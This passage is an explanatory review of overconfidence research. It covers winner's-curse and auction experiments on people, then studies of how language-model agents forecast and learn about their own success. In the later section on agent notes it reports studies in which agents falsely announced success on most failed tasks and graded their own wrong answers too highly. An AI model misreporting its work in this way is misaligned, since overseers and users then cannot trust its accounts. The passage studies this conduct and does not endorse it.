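To correct the overconfident manager's mistake, someone has to create a situation in which the two explanations predict different results. The manager keeps giving the employee a freedom of 14 and getting an output of 37. If required to raise freedom to 20, the manager would expect output to fall to 34, but it would rise to 40. No estimate of the employee's ability is consistent with both outputs unless the manager's own ability is 20 or less.

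The manager's first round had already produced this clue. But as the manager settles on one action, results from other actions become a shrinking share of the record, and past errors look like ordinary noise. Heidhues and colleagues point out that regularly forcing the manager to take different actions would reveal the mismatch. This still wouldn't convince a manager who refused to consider that their ability might be lower.

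Changing the environment while ability stays the same also separates the two explanations. A manager who works with many employees, and knows that employees have an average ability of 20, can't keep blaming each of them for the missing 3 points. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq prove that regular changes of this kind eventually eliminate overconfidence in agents that haven't ruled out the truth about their ability. The agents don't have to choose the changes themselves, so automatic job rotation would work. The hidden number in the Bonn experiment also changed every round while each person's IQ rank stayed the same, which may have helped participants correct their beliefs about their rank.

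The reverse is to keep the environment and change the person. If a manager whose ability is known to be 20 took over the same employee and gave them a freedom of 20, the output of 40 would show that the employee's ability is 20 as well. Other people's results are less useful when nobody knows their ability. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq warn that someone who has failed repeatedly may attribute a colleague's success in the same conditions to luck.

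## Experiments on people who repeat the same mistake

In some experiments, people keep overbidding even though the odds never change and they see the result of every round. This is harder to explain than overconfidence that comes from blaming the wrong cause or learning from a selected record. These people see every outcome and have no employee to blame, so repeating the task should correct their overestimate.

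### Acquiring a company

William Samuelson and Max Bazerman published the best-known of these problems in 1985. A buyer makes a single offer for a company. The company is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to its present owner, and it is worth 50% more to the buyer. The owner knows what the company is worth and accepts any offer that covers its value to him, but the buyer must bid without knowing that value.

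Most people reason from averages. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2007) gives a typical explanation, which is that the company is worth 50 on average and therefore 75 to the buyer, so an offer of 65 gives both sides a profit.

The trouble is that the owner refuses whenever the company is worth more than the offer. If the owner accepts an offer of b, the company's value to the owner must lie between 0 and b, and it averages b/2. To the buyer it is worth 1.5 times as much, or 3b/4. The buyer's average gain from an accepted offer is therefore

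3b/4 − b = −b/4.

Every positive offer up to 100 loses money on average, so the best offer is zero. A buyer who offers 60 and reasons from averages expects to gain 15 if the owner accepts, but loses 15 on average. This is the winner's curse with one bidder, because the owner's acceptance, like winning an auction, is bad news about the value of what is being sold.

Thaler reports that in the original experiment more than 90% of people offered something, and most offered between 50 and 75. Playing for real money lowered the offers only a little.

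### Twenty rounds of feedback

To test whether people learn from their losses after making this mistake, Sheryl Weiner, Bazerman and John Carroll gave the problem to 69 MBA students, who each played it 20 times for money. After every round, the students learned what the company was worth, whether the owner had accepted, and how much they had made or lost. According to Thaler, only five of the 69 learned to offer a dollar or less, starting on average in the eighth round. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average offer drifted up towards the end.

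In *An evaluation of learning in the bilateral winner's curse*, Ball, Bazerman and Carroll (1991) also had people play the owner. An owner sees which offers to accept at each value, so people might have learned from the role why buyers lose. Neither playing the owner nor repeated feedback eliminated the winner's curse.

Later experimenters changed the numbers, asked people to compare versions of the problem, showed them their full history of offers and results, and replaced the computerised owner with a person. None of these changes helped people understand the task better.

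### Why the results teach so little

Part of the difficulty is that most rounds seem to give the buyer no reason to offer less. The table shows the expected results of 100 offers of 60.

| Company's value to the owner | Rounds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 40 | 40 | the owner accepts and the buyer loses up to 60 |
| 40 to 60 | 20 | the owner accepts and the buyer gains up to 30 |
| 60 to 100 | 40 | the owner refuses, and the buyer sees that a higher offer would have gained 30 to 50 |

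In hindsight, the best offer in any round is what the company was worth to its owner, since the owner would have accepted it and the buyer would have gained half that amount. So if a buyer keeps adjusting towards the best offer for the previous round, their offers will hover around 50 and they will lose 6.25 per round on average. Seeing the value of every company, including the ones the owner kept, doesn't help a buyer who uses the information this way.

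Chance also makes the losses hard to notice. *Overcoming the winner's curse* attributes the curse's persistence partly to ambiguous feedback, because good choices and good results are only partly correlated. At an offer of 60, the buyer loses an average of 9 per round, counting refusals as zero, but single results have a standard deviation of about 21. The average loss takes about 23 rounds to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real loss from bad luck. By the same threshold, finding out that 60 is worse than 50 takes nearly 400 rounds at each price. A buyer who used the revealed values to calculate what both offers would have earned in each round would still need about 50 rounds.

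Noise can't be the whole explanation, though. A buyer who offers 60 and expects to gain 15 each time the offer is accepted expects to gain 9 per round. The actual average is a loss of 9, and the difference should be clear after about six rounds. People therefore have enough evidence to reject their forecast long before they have enough to find a better offer. Thaler reports the students' offers but not the earnings they expected, so some may have realised they were losing money without seeing what to change.

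### Auctions with more rivals

The winner of an auction can lose money even when bidders, on average, underestimate what they are bidding for. Thaler describes 48 auctions in which business students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the highest bidders didn't share the group's pessimism, and their winning bids averaged $10.01.

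Unlike those students, who got no feedback until the end, Kagel and Levin's bidders took part in a series of auctions and saw all the bids after each one. Each bidder had an estimate within a known distance of the true value, as in the earlier example. In groups of three to five, they made about 65% of the profit that theory predicts for bidders who allow correctly for the winner's curse. In groups of six or seven, they lost an average of $0.88 per auction, when the theory predicted a profit of $4.68.

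Players in these experiments typically started in small groups and then moved to larger ones. With more rivals, they should have subtracted more from their estimates, but they bid more aggressively. They seem to have learned roughly what to bid against a few rivals without learning why those bids worked.

Professional bidders had the same problem. Dyer, Kagel and Levin recruited managers from construction firms for laboratory auctions in which the lowest bid wins, as in a construction tender. The winner tends to be whoever underestimated the cost most. The managers did no better than students. The researchers concluded that managers avoid the winner's curse at work by using rules of thumb tied to familiar features of a job, and that the laboratory auctions lacked those features.

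### Learning and leaving

A group's average earnings can rise without any bidder learning to bid better. Suppose four of ten bidders lose an average of $5 per auction and the other six gain an average of $1. The group's average is a loss of $1.40. If the four go bankrupt and drop out, the average rises to a gain of $1.

In *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects in Common Value Auction Experiments*, Casari, Ham and Kagel (2006) tried to separate this effect from real learning. Students bid in groups of six, and each student had an estimate within $15 of the item's true value. They had to bid $10.71 less than their estimate to break even. They took part in up to 30 auctions one week and 36 the next, and anyone who ran out of money had to stop bidding for that week.

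Average profit rose from a loss of $2.47 per auction in the first week to a gain of $0.75 in the second. But 37% of the students had gone bankrupt in the first week, and students who had earned less were less likely to come back.

To measure how much this mattered, the researchers varied how much money students could lose and their incentive to return for a second week. Of the students who started with the usual $10, 46% went bankrupt, compared with 20% of those who started with $15 and also got small random payments between auctions. On the usual terms, 40% of students missed the second week, compared with 4% of those who had to return to collect a $20 fee and half of their first week's earnings.

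These comparisons showed that earlier studies had probably underestimated how much individuals learned during the first week and overestimated how much they learned between the two weeks. Individual learning in the first week had been harder to see, apparently because bankruptcy removed many of the worst bidders before they could improve. Women, for example, started out bidding worse than men but caught up by the end of the session if they had enough cash to keep going. Most of the improvement between the two weeks came from better bidders being more likely to return.

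Students with below-median scores on college entrance tests still overbid on average in the second week, and economics and business students continued to do worse than other students. So a market full of sensible, experienced bidders is only weak evidence that losing money teaches people to bid sensibly.

### Does the curse fade with experience?

Economists disagree about whether this mistake can last once people know how others behave. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, trace the dispute to the theory of cursed equilibrium, which Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2005. A "cursed" player knows how often other people take each action, but ignores what those actions reveal. In the company problem, a cursed buyer knows that an offer of 40 succeeds 40% of the time, but thinks the company is worth 75 on average whether or not the owner accepts. This buyer chooses the b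 that maximises

(b/100) × (75 − b),

and so offers 37.5. That is lower than most of the offers in the early experiments, but close to the average in most of Charness and Levin's.

Cohen and Li see a tension in this theory, because people who learn from experience how often others accept or bid should also learn that they are losing money. The economist Drew Fudenberg argued in 2006 that because people usually become less cursed with experience, "the curse, while real, is not an equilibrium phenomenon". Eyster and Rabin had suggested that people might get only partial feedback. Cohen and Li reply that a defence based on learning suits experienced players, but economists often use the theory to explain one-off events such as buying a particular company.

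Their own theory keeps the mistake but drops the assumption that people know how others behave. It assumes only that people can work out what others might sensibly do, given that everyone makes the mistake. They illustrate it with a game that can be pictured as an investment decision. Three quarters of projects are good, and an expert who can tell which ones are good joins only those. An investor who can't tell decides whether to enter a project, with these payoffs.

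| | Good project | Bad project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert joins | +1 | +1 |
| Expert stays out | −1 | −5 |

Because the expert stays out only when the project is bad, the investor's average payoff from entering is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−5) = −0.5. A cursed investor knows that the expert joins three quarters of projects, but thinks that projects without the expert are as likely to be good as any others. This investor therefore expects entering without the expert to be worth ¾ × (−1) + ¼ × (−5) = −2. Entering in general then seems to be worth ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−2) = 0.25, so the investor enters.

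The same mistake can also make people too cautious. In 1994, Charles Holt and Roger Sherman varied the range of company values, and people offered too little in some cases and too much in others. If the values run from 50 to 100, the best offer is 100, which every owner accepts, and the buyer gains 12.5 on average. A cursed buyer would offer only about 81, without realising that a higher offer also brings in better companies. The low offers suggest that people in these experiments overlook what an owner's acceptance implies about the company's value, and are not simply hopeful.

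Cohen and Li conclude from earlier laboratory work that the winner's curse survives high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only in extremely experienced bidders. It may fade partly because losing bidders drop out. Outside the laboratory, Arroyabe and Hussinger, in *Acquisition experience and the winner's curse in corporate acquisitions*, find that experience with acquisitions doesn't prevent firms from overpaying. Dyer and colleagues expected the curse to be strongest in new markets and in markets where participants come and go. Both sides of the dispute could accept this, because a market can keep producing cursed bids if newcomers replace the people who have learned or left.

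### Choosing tasks by one's own skill

In the company problem, a buyer's chances depend on the offer, not on any special ability. People who choose a task or enter a competition must also judge their own skill. Camerer and Lovallo found in 1999 that overconfidence predicts excess entry into competitions, with more people entering than the prizes can reward.

Entrants also need to consider who else will enter. If only the better half of potential entrants enter, someone who is better than 70% of the full pool beats just 40% of their rivals, though they might expect to beat most of them. This is much like the auction problem, since in both cases the competitors have selected themselves.

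Letting people opt out can reduce errors if the people who are wrong are also less confident. In *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) tested this on 15 well-known reasoning problems. After answering each one, people in groups of ten could bet on their answer, bid for a bonus that paid out if it was right, or vote for it as the group's decision.

Suppose three people in ten have the right answer. If everyone bets the same amount, 30% of the money is on the right answer. If those three bet 80 points each and the others bet 40, the share rises to 46%. If the three bet 50 and the others 60, it falls to 26%. The outcome depends on people's discrimination, meaning how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If everyone's confidence and bids rise by the same amount, the same people still win the auction.

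In the experiment, people were overconfident on average in all 15 problems, but the correlation between confidence and being right ranged from −0.13 to 0.39. This correlation strongly predicted how much self-selection helped. Self-selection improved results most on problems about compound interest. It made results slightly worse on the company problem, because people who had made the best offer didn't bet more than those who hadn't. The researchers left out feedback, so this result shows only the effect of who takes part. It suggests that a market can't rely on people who would make this mistake to stay away.

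In *Choosing Complexity*, Gill and Qiao (2026) had 307 students choose between easier and harder tasks. Each task required typing 20 letters in a minute according to a rule, without a mistake. In one pair, students earned $5 for succeeding with the easier rule, $9 for succeeding with the harder one, and $1 for failing with either. The harder rule was therefore the better choice for students who were more than half as likely to succeed with it as with the easier one.

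Students sorted themselves partly by skill. In the other pair, 56% of those who chose the harder rule succeeded, compared with 43% in pilot sessions where students had no choice. But among students of equal ability, those who had overestimated their score on an 11-question reasoning test by two questions were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose the harder rule than those who had underestimated it by two.

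The researchers faced the selective labels problem themselves, because they saw each student's result only for the chosen rule. They used a statistical model to estimate how each student would have done on the other rule. From this, the researchers estimated that about 75% of choices were right and that students who chose wrongly always picked a rule that was too hard. Students overestimating their ability can't fully explain this pattern, because their errors about their test scores were roughly balanced between overestimates and underestimates. Some may have misjudged the rules or enjoyed a challenge, and the pattern also depends on the model being right.

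The students had only two choices each, which gave them little chance to learn. Picking a rule that is too hard is at least a mistake that further attempts can reveal.

### Confidence that grows before the decision

People can also become more confident while they are still deciding. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) gave entrepreneurs in South Korea and the United States a description of a possible business, followed by four more pieces of information. The researchers had tested and rewritten the four pieces until they favoured neither accepting nor rejecting the business. After each piece, the entrepreneurs rated how attractive it made the business and how likely they were to commit to it.

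The 68 entrepreneurs in the analysis tended to read the neutral information as support for the way they were already leaning. The more confident they were, the more they did this, and those who did it more gained more confidence. Average confidence rose from 31 to 53 on a 100-point scale. The entrepreneurs were unaware of the bias, since their ratings of their own bias were unrelated to how biased they were.

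This pattern appeared in people who accepted the business and in people who rejected it. With a real business, results could eventually correct the people who accepted it but not those who rejected it. The businesses in the experiment were hypothetical, so nobody saw any results. The experiment also had no comparison group that read the same information without deciding, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from deciding.

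### When people learned

People avoid the company mistake much more often when someone else works out the result of each offer. Charness and Levin first removed the owner from the problem. Participants saw 100 cards on a screen, made an offer and turned over a card. If the offer covered the card's value, they paid the offer and received one and a half times the value. They still overbid, so the mistake doesn't depend on misjudging another person.

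The researchers then used only two values, 0 and 99. The only sensible offers were then 0 and 99, and offering 99 gave an equal chance of gaining 49.5 or losing 99. People made the better offer, 0, in only about 30% to 60% of rounds. But when the researchers described the same options to other people as simple lotteries, about 80% made the best choice. Most people can evidently recognise a bad gamble but find it difficult to work out in advance what it will mean if their offer succeeds.

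More detailed instructions with more examples also helped. Practice on an easier version helped too. People who started with two values were more likely to offer nothing when they moved on to 100.

Bidders in Casari and colleagues' auctions could improve without working any of this out, by bidding a little less whenever they saw a winner lose money. When a winner overpaid, the other bidders could see that they would have lost money at that price too, so the whole group could learn from one person's loss. In the company problem, by contrast, every refusal looks like a missed profit. The bidders also needed enough money to keep bidding after their early mistakes. The number of rivals stayed the same, so a habit that worked in one auction worked in the next.

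Habits learned this way may not carry over to a different role. Charness and Levin cite a 2005 study in which Glenn Harrison and John List found that experienced people largely avoided the winner's curse when bidding in familiar roles but often suffered it in unfamiliar ones.

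## Experiments on language-model agents

The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues comes closest to testing whether an agent stays overconfident after experience with tasks it chose itself. The models were given results only for the contracts they accepted, but the researchers knew how the declined ones would have turned out.

A language-model agent can learn from experience in three ways. Earlier tasks and results can stay in its context, which is the text it reads before it answers. It can write notes and reread them in later sessions. Or its developers can train it on the results, which changes the model itself. The contract experiment tests the first way. Researchers have tested the other two, but only on tasks that the agents could not decline.

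The models were overconfident before they saw any contracts. In a separate test, Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and every model overestimated its success rate. Most still ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but this pattern did not hold for the Llama or GPT models. The researchers switched off reasoning in the newest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because a model that could reason first might solve the task before making its forecast.

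*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a later study that includes Claude Sonnet 5, also found that self-prediction doesn't improve much with capability. Leading models predicted their own behaviour no better than small models did, and their predictions fitted the small models' behaviour about as well as their own. The predictions covered both ability and habits such as flattery. If forecasts of success work the same way, they start from a general idea of what AI systems can do, and each model has to learn from experience what is particular to it.

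### Nine contracts

Each model went through 512 series of nine contracts, one for each possible sequence of solvable and unsolvable contracts. Every contract therefore had an even chance of being solvable, whatever came before it. A model that accepted everything or declined everything would earn nothing on average. A model with perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

The table shows how some of the models changed between the first contract and the ninth.

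| Model | Average forecast | Contracts accepted | AUROC | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | hardly changed | hardly changed | rose slightly | stayed near zero |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | fell somewhat | fell to about half by the fifth contract | did not improve | rose |
| GPT-4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models | fell | fell sharply | rose slightly | rose sharply |

Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, although it was more capable than some of them. Several smaller models got worse at ranking contracts over time. At the end, every model's average forecast across all the contracts offered was still above 0.5.

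Profits rose mainly because the models accepted fewer contracts. If a model accepts a share H of the solvable contracts and a share F of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract offered, in dollars, is

½ (H − F).

Suppose a model's AUROC is 0.7, and its forecasts for solvable and unsolvable contracts follow bell curves of equal width. If its cut-off is so low that it accepts 95% of contracts, it takes 98% of the solvable ones and 92% of the unsolvable ones, and earns about 3 cents per contract. If it raises the cut-off until it accepts half, it takes 64% of the solvable ones and 36% of the unsolvable ones, and earns about 14 cents per contract, even though its ranking of the contracts hasn't changed. As explained earlier, an agent that starts out accepting too much can make this correction from its own log. These models did start out that way.

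The instructions may have caused part of the change in the models' behavior. They stated that some contracts were very hard, and that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence that called for more care in future. All the models got these instructions, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from learning from results rather than following the reminder. GPT-4.1 hardly changed even with the reminder.

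### Did the models act on their forecasts?

A model could choose poorly because its forecasts are wrong or because it doesn't act on them. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had made or lost so far, then found the forecast cut-off in each group that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. Nearly all decisions were consistent with these cut-offs, so the models mostly acted on their forecasts, and their losses came from the forecasts being too high.

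This evidence is weaker for models that accepted almost every contract. If a model accepts 95% of contracts, a cut-off of zero fits 95% of its decisions whatever its forecasts are. The models also gave the forecast and the decision in the same line of text, which may have made the two more likely to agree.

The researchers then used the cut-offs to work out how much each model seemed to value money. For a model with wealth w, rearranging the earlier condition for indifference at the cut-off τ gives

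u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − τ) / τ) × (u(w) − u(w − 1)).

With a cut-off of 0.6, each extra dollar is worth two thirds as much as the one before. Barkan and colleagues found that every model preferred more money to less, as a rational agent should. But any cut-off τ between 0 and 1 would produce this result, because (1 − τ)/τ is then always positive. The models' consistent use of a cut-off is better evidence that they were rational.

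The estimates also suggest that every model was risk-averse, which could explain why acceptance rates fell much more than forecasts. If most forecasts are near 0.8 and the cut-off is 0.75, lowering the forecasts by 0.1 turns most acceptances into refusals.

Another possible explanation is that some models learned to discount their own forecasts. If the contracts to which a model gave an 80% chance of success succeeded only half the time, it could keep forecasting 80% for similar contracts but decline them. It would look risk-averse in this analysis, although it was correcting for overconfidence, and its stated forecasts would understate how much it had learned.

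### What an ideal learner would do

Barkan and colleagues stress that the models kept forecasting above 0.5 although they could complete only half the contracts. An ideal learner would have done the same, because eight results aren't much evidence.

Suppose an agent starts with a Beta(8, 2) belief about its success rate, which means that it treats its first impression as a record of eight successes and two failures. Its first forecast is 0.8. It then attempts eight contracts and succeeds at four, so its forecast becomes

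(8 + 4) / (10 + 8) = 0.67.

The agent began overconfident by 0.30 and is still overconfident by 0.17, though it has made no mistake in learning. An agent with a true success rate of 0.8 would do this badly about 6% of the time, so the agent would be wrong to lower its forecast straight to 0.5. If it started with the same belief and half of its attempts succeeded, its forecast would take about 50 attempts to fall to 0.55.

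How far the forecast should move depends on how much weight the first impression deserves.

| Weight of the first forecast, in attempts | Forecast after four successes in eight |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.76 |
| 112 | 0.78 |

The forecast stays above 0.5 in every row, so a final forecast above 0.5 can't show that a model failed to learn. The size of the change is more informative. A model that moved only from 0.80 to 0.78 would be giving its first impression the weight of more than a hundred attempts, which is hard to defend when the model has just read in its instructions that some contracts are very hard. GPT-4.1's lack of movement therefore looks like a failure to learn. Much of the overconfidence left in models like Claude Sonnet 3.5 could be due to too little evidence. Separating these two causes more exactly would require knowing how confident each model was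 in its first forecast, which nobody measured.

Choosing makes the evidence thinner still. If the agent with the Beta(8, 2) belief accepts only four of the eight contracts and succeeds at three, its forecast falls just to 11/14, or 0.79. By declining contracts it would have failed, it has protected its profits and also avoided some of the results that would have lowered its forecast. (The calculation treats all contracts as one kind of task. An agent that can tell them apart should compare its results with its forecasts for the contracts it accepted, and keep a separate forecast for the rest.)

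### Forecasts while the work is under way

An agent can also revise its forecast during a task, before it knows the result. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude set-ups 499 software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The agents could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and gave a new forecast after each call.

The researchers expected forecasts to improve as the agents got to know the problem, but they mostly didn't. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models got better at ranking tasks at first, because their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve. Later their confidence slowly rose on the other problems too, and their AUROC, which measures this ranking, fell below its starting value.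 Models that reasoned before answering did no better than models that didn't.

Kaddour and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro. One agent did the work, and a second agent running on the same model made the forecasts. Before the work began, the second agent could read the code but not run it. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done so far, and afterwards it saw the finished solution. The table shows the average forecasts as percentages.

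| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems solved | 35 | 22 | 27 |
| Forecast before the work | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| Halfway | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| After the work | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |

The agents lost confidence during the work and regained it when they saw a finished solution. Neither change depended much on whether the solution worked. Claude's forecasts fell by an average of 46 points on problems it went on to solve and 38 points on those it failed. Seeing the solution didn't make the agents better at telling solved problems from failed ones. AUROC was slightly lower after the work than before it for all three models, although with only 100 problems the differences could be due to chance.

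Claude models grew more confident as the work progressed in one study and less confident in the other. This may be because the forecaster was the working agent in the first study and an observer in the second, but the models and problems also differed. The agents in both studies never found out whether earlier solutions had passed, so these experiments show how agents judge partial work, not how they learn from outcomes.

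Asking several models doesn't fix the overconfidence. On 87% of problems, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the agent would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. A preference for their own work doesn't seem to cause the models' overconfidence. In a smaller comparison, GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's solutions higher than its own.

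*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate, with all three methods of asking for it. The confidence still helped to rank attempts.

### Lower forecasts or better ones

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence. Suppose a reviewer gives an 80% chance of success to both a solution that works and one that doesn't. The instruction could lead it to lower both forecasts to 70%, which would bring the average closer to the actual success rate without separating the two solutions. Or it might lower only the forecast for the faulty solution, which would also improve discrimination.

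Kaddour and colleagues distinguished the two by measuring how far forecasts fell on working and faulty solutions separately.

| | Fall on working solutions | Fall on faulty solutions | AUROC before and after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55, 0.64 |

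For GPT, looking for bugs only produced a uniform shift. Gemini and Claude seem to have found real faults, but each result, taken alone, could be due to chance.

To show that GPT had gained nothing more than a shift, the researchers compared it with Platt scaling, a standard form of recalibration. If s is the original forecast or a simple function of it, the new forecast is

1 / (1 + exp(−(As + B))),

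where A and B are the two numbers that best fit the observed results. This brought GPT's calibration error down from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting instruction. (Calibration error here is the average gap between forecasts and success rates after grouping similar forecasts together.)

Kaddour and colleagues don't state which results they used to fit A and B. If they fitted and tested on the same 100 problems, a figure near zero is almost guaranteed, because fitting B makes the average forecast equal the success rate on those problems. A figure of 0.01 would be suspiciously low for new problems, because even an agent that always forecast its true success rate of 35% would typically be off by about 0.04 over 100 problems by chance. So the result shows that GPT's forecasts were mostly wrong in their overall level, but not that recalibration would work this well on new problems.

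Recalibrated forecasts would also be of limited use here. With an AUROC of 0.58, nearly all of them would be close to 35%. At stakes of +1 and −1, the agent would decline almost every problem, including the 35 it could solve.

### What an agent knows and what it can check

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents predict their scores more accurately when they have more information about the task. The agents had to find and operate specialist AI models for four scientific jobs, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. The researchers varied what they told the agents, how long the agents could work, how they reasoned, how firmly the instructions asked them to check their answers, and which of three Qwen3.5 models they ran on. Some agents had to predict their score when they handed in their answer, rather than estimate their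 chance of success before starting.

On average, the agents expected higher scores than they got. The smallest model overestimated the most, while the middle and largest models were about equally overconfident. Reasoning made almost no difference. Giving the agents a full recipe for the task reduced the error most, partly because it raised their scores.

Firmer instructions to check the work barely changed what the agents did. Even when told not to submit an answer unless their own check was convincing, they compared the answer with known results in only 22% of runs, up from 19% without that instruction. In about three quarters of runs, they checked only that the answer was in the right format. When the researchers gave two models, Qwen3.5-122B and Step-3.7-Flash, a tool that scored their current answer, the share of runs with a real check roughly tripled, and the calibration error fell sharply.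 The tool used the correct answers, which an agent at work wouldn't have.

One of the four jobs was a set of multiple-choice questions about astronomy. The specialist model answered 67% correctly, while the agents' own models could answer 97% without help. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and got about 69% right. They may have assumed that a specialist would be more accurate than they were. Since they rarely compared its answers with their own, they got no evidence against that assumption, like the greedy agent that never tries the better option. But even with the scoring tool, the agents did little better.

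The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 5, which predicted its scores better than the largest Qwen model.

Scores also varied a lot from run to run. Across the four jobs, 42% of set-ups finished the job in some of their five runs but not in others. A single failure is therefore weak evidence about an agent's chances of success, even if it tries the same task again.

### Longer records in the context

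Nine contracts give a model little to learn from. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used longer records, though of exam questions rather than agent tasks. Each of 18 models answered 50 questions per session, drawn from 20 subjects, while a simulated user commented on the answers. The comments were sometimes wrong or missing. The researchers then asked the model to estimate its accuracy in each subject, either from the record of the session or with no record.

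For 15 of the 18 models, the estimates were less accurate with the record than without it. With the record, the average error rose from 14 to 16 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and from 26 to 29 for Claude Opus 4.7. The increase was much larger for some models, such as GLM-5, whose error rose from 10 points to 43.

Flawed feedback caused much of the problem. In a separate test on 398 questions with correct feedback on every answer, GPT-5.5 was off by 1 point. When the researchers reversed 30% of the feedback, its error rose to 29 points. Missing feedback also contributed. When Yin and colleagues tallied the comments by subject, the average error was 15 points. Correcting the wrong comments reduced it to 11, and filling in the missing ones removed the rest.

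Each session also had only two or three questions per subject, so there was little evidence about any one subject. For 14 of the 18 models, using a single average for every subject was more accurate than any of the four methods that estimated each subject separately. An agent that sorts its experience into many kinds of task will have the same difficulty.

Without a record, all ten models that answered more than 85% of questions correctly underestimated their accuracy, by 2 to 68 points. A model that is right 93% of the time can overestimate its accuracy by at most 7 points. Most of the agents in the other experiments succeeded much less often, so their overconfidence on hard tasks doesn't prove that models overrate themselves on all tasks.

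When Yin and colleagues gave the models their true success rates, all 18 repeated them exactly. This suggests that software should do the counting, so that the model only has to read the result. Fang, Zhao and Cheng tried something similar in *Credence Calibration Game?* (2025), where, according to Barkan and colleagues, they added a summary of past successes and failures to the prompt to improve calibration. The contract experiment went further by measuring how experience changed the models' decisions and profits, but it gave them the full history and a running total of their earnings, not their success rates.

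A record of failures can also make an agent perform worse. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that agents doing simulated household tasks were more likely to finish when the researchers removed earlier failed actions from the context. These were failures within a single task. If failures on earlier tasks have the same effect, an agent that has just failed several times should lower its forecast of success, both because the failures are evidence about its ability and because having them in its context makes it less likely to succeed.

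### Notes that agents write for themselves

An agent that keeps notes between sessions may record the wrong outcome. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that announce when they have finished, using a set of everyday app tasks called AppWorld. In 75.8% of their failures, the agents claimed to have succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds at 40% of its tasks and builds its log from its own announcements. Its recorded success rate would be

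0.40 + 0.60 × 0.758 = 85%.

More attempts wouldn't correct this figure, just as they didn't help the agent that forgot half of its failures. Using another language model as a judge doesn't reliably help either, because judges tend to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task is done.

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in agents that grade their past work and use the grades to decide which episodes to consult later. The agents graded wrong answers too highly and then reused those answers. Regrading the episodes with a stronger model or one from another developer didn't automatically solve the problem.

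Notes based on true outcomes can err in the other direction. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models a routine job and two tools, one of which had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. Each model read an account of a previous run and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then saw the lesson, the previous result and the tools' full success records, and chose a tool for the next run.

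When the better tool had failed by chance, the models chose the worse one 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note instead. Lessons from lucky successes with the worse tool had no detectable effect of this kind. So the lessons from failures made some models abandon a good option after bad luck, as in the hot stove effect, even though one more failure barely changed the better tool's record. Most of the effect came from jobs where the record didn't rule out a lasting fault. The effect was less than a quarter as large where the record stated that failures were independent of each other.

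The effect was clear in Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4, Grok 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max. It was small or absent in Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Nakayashiki measured which tool the models chose and didn't ask them to forecast their success. The newest models in the contract experiment were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so neither study shows whether the models of late 2026 would lower their forecasts after failing contracts they had chosen.

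### Training on outcomes

An agent can be trained on far more outcomes than fit in its context or notes. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, to state at each step how likely it was to finish the task. In simulated household tasks, training the model on its own attempts reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate.

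In a separate test on recorded attempts from three environments, training raised the forecasts' AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. These figures overstate the forecasts' skill, because long attempts tend to fail. A formula that used only the step number and output length did better than the trained forecasts in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the influence of these two factors, the trained forecasts still had an AUROC of 0.63–0.81, while the untrained ones were close to chance.

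The trained agent mostly improved at recognising, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. This is the skill an agent needs when it decides which tasks to accept. The trained agent had more difficulty telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones.

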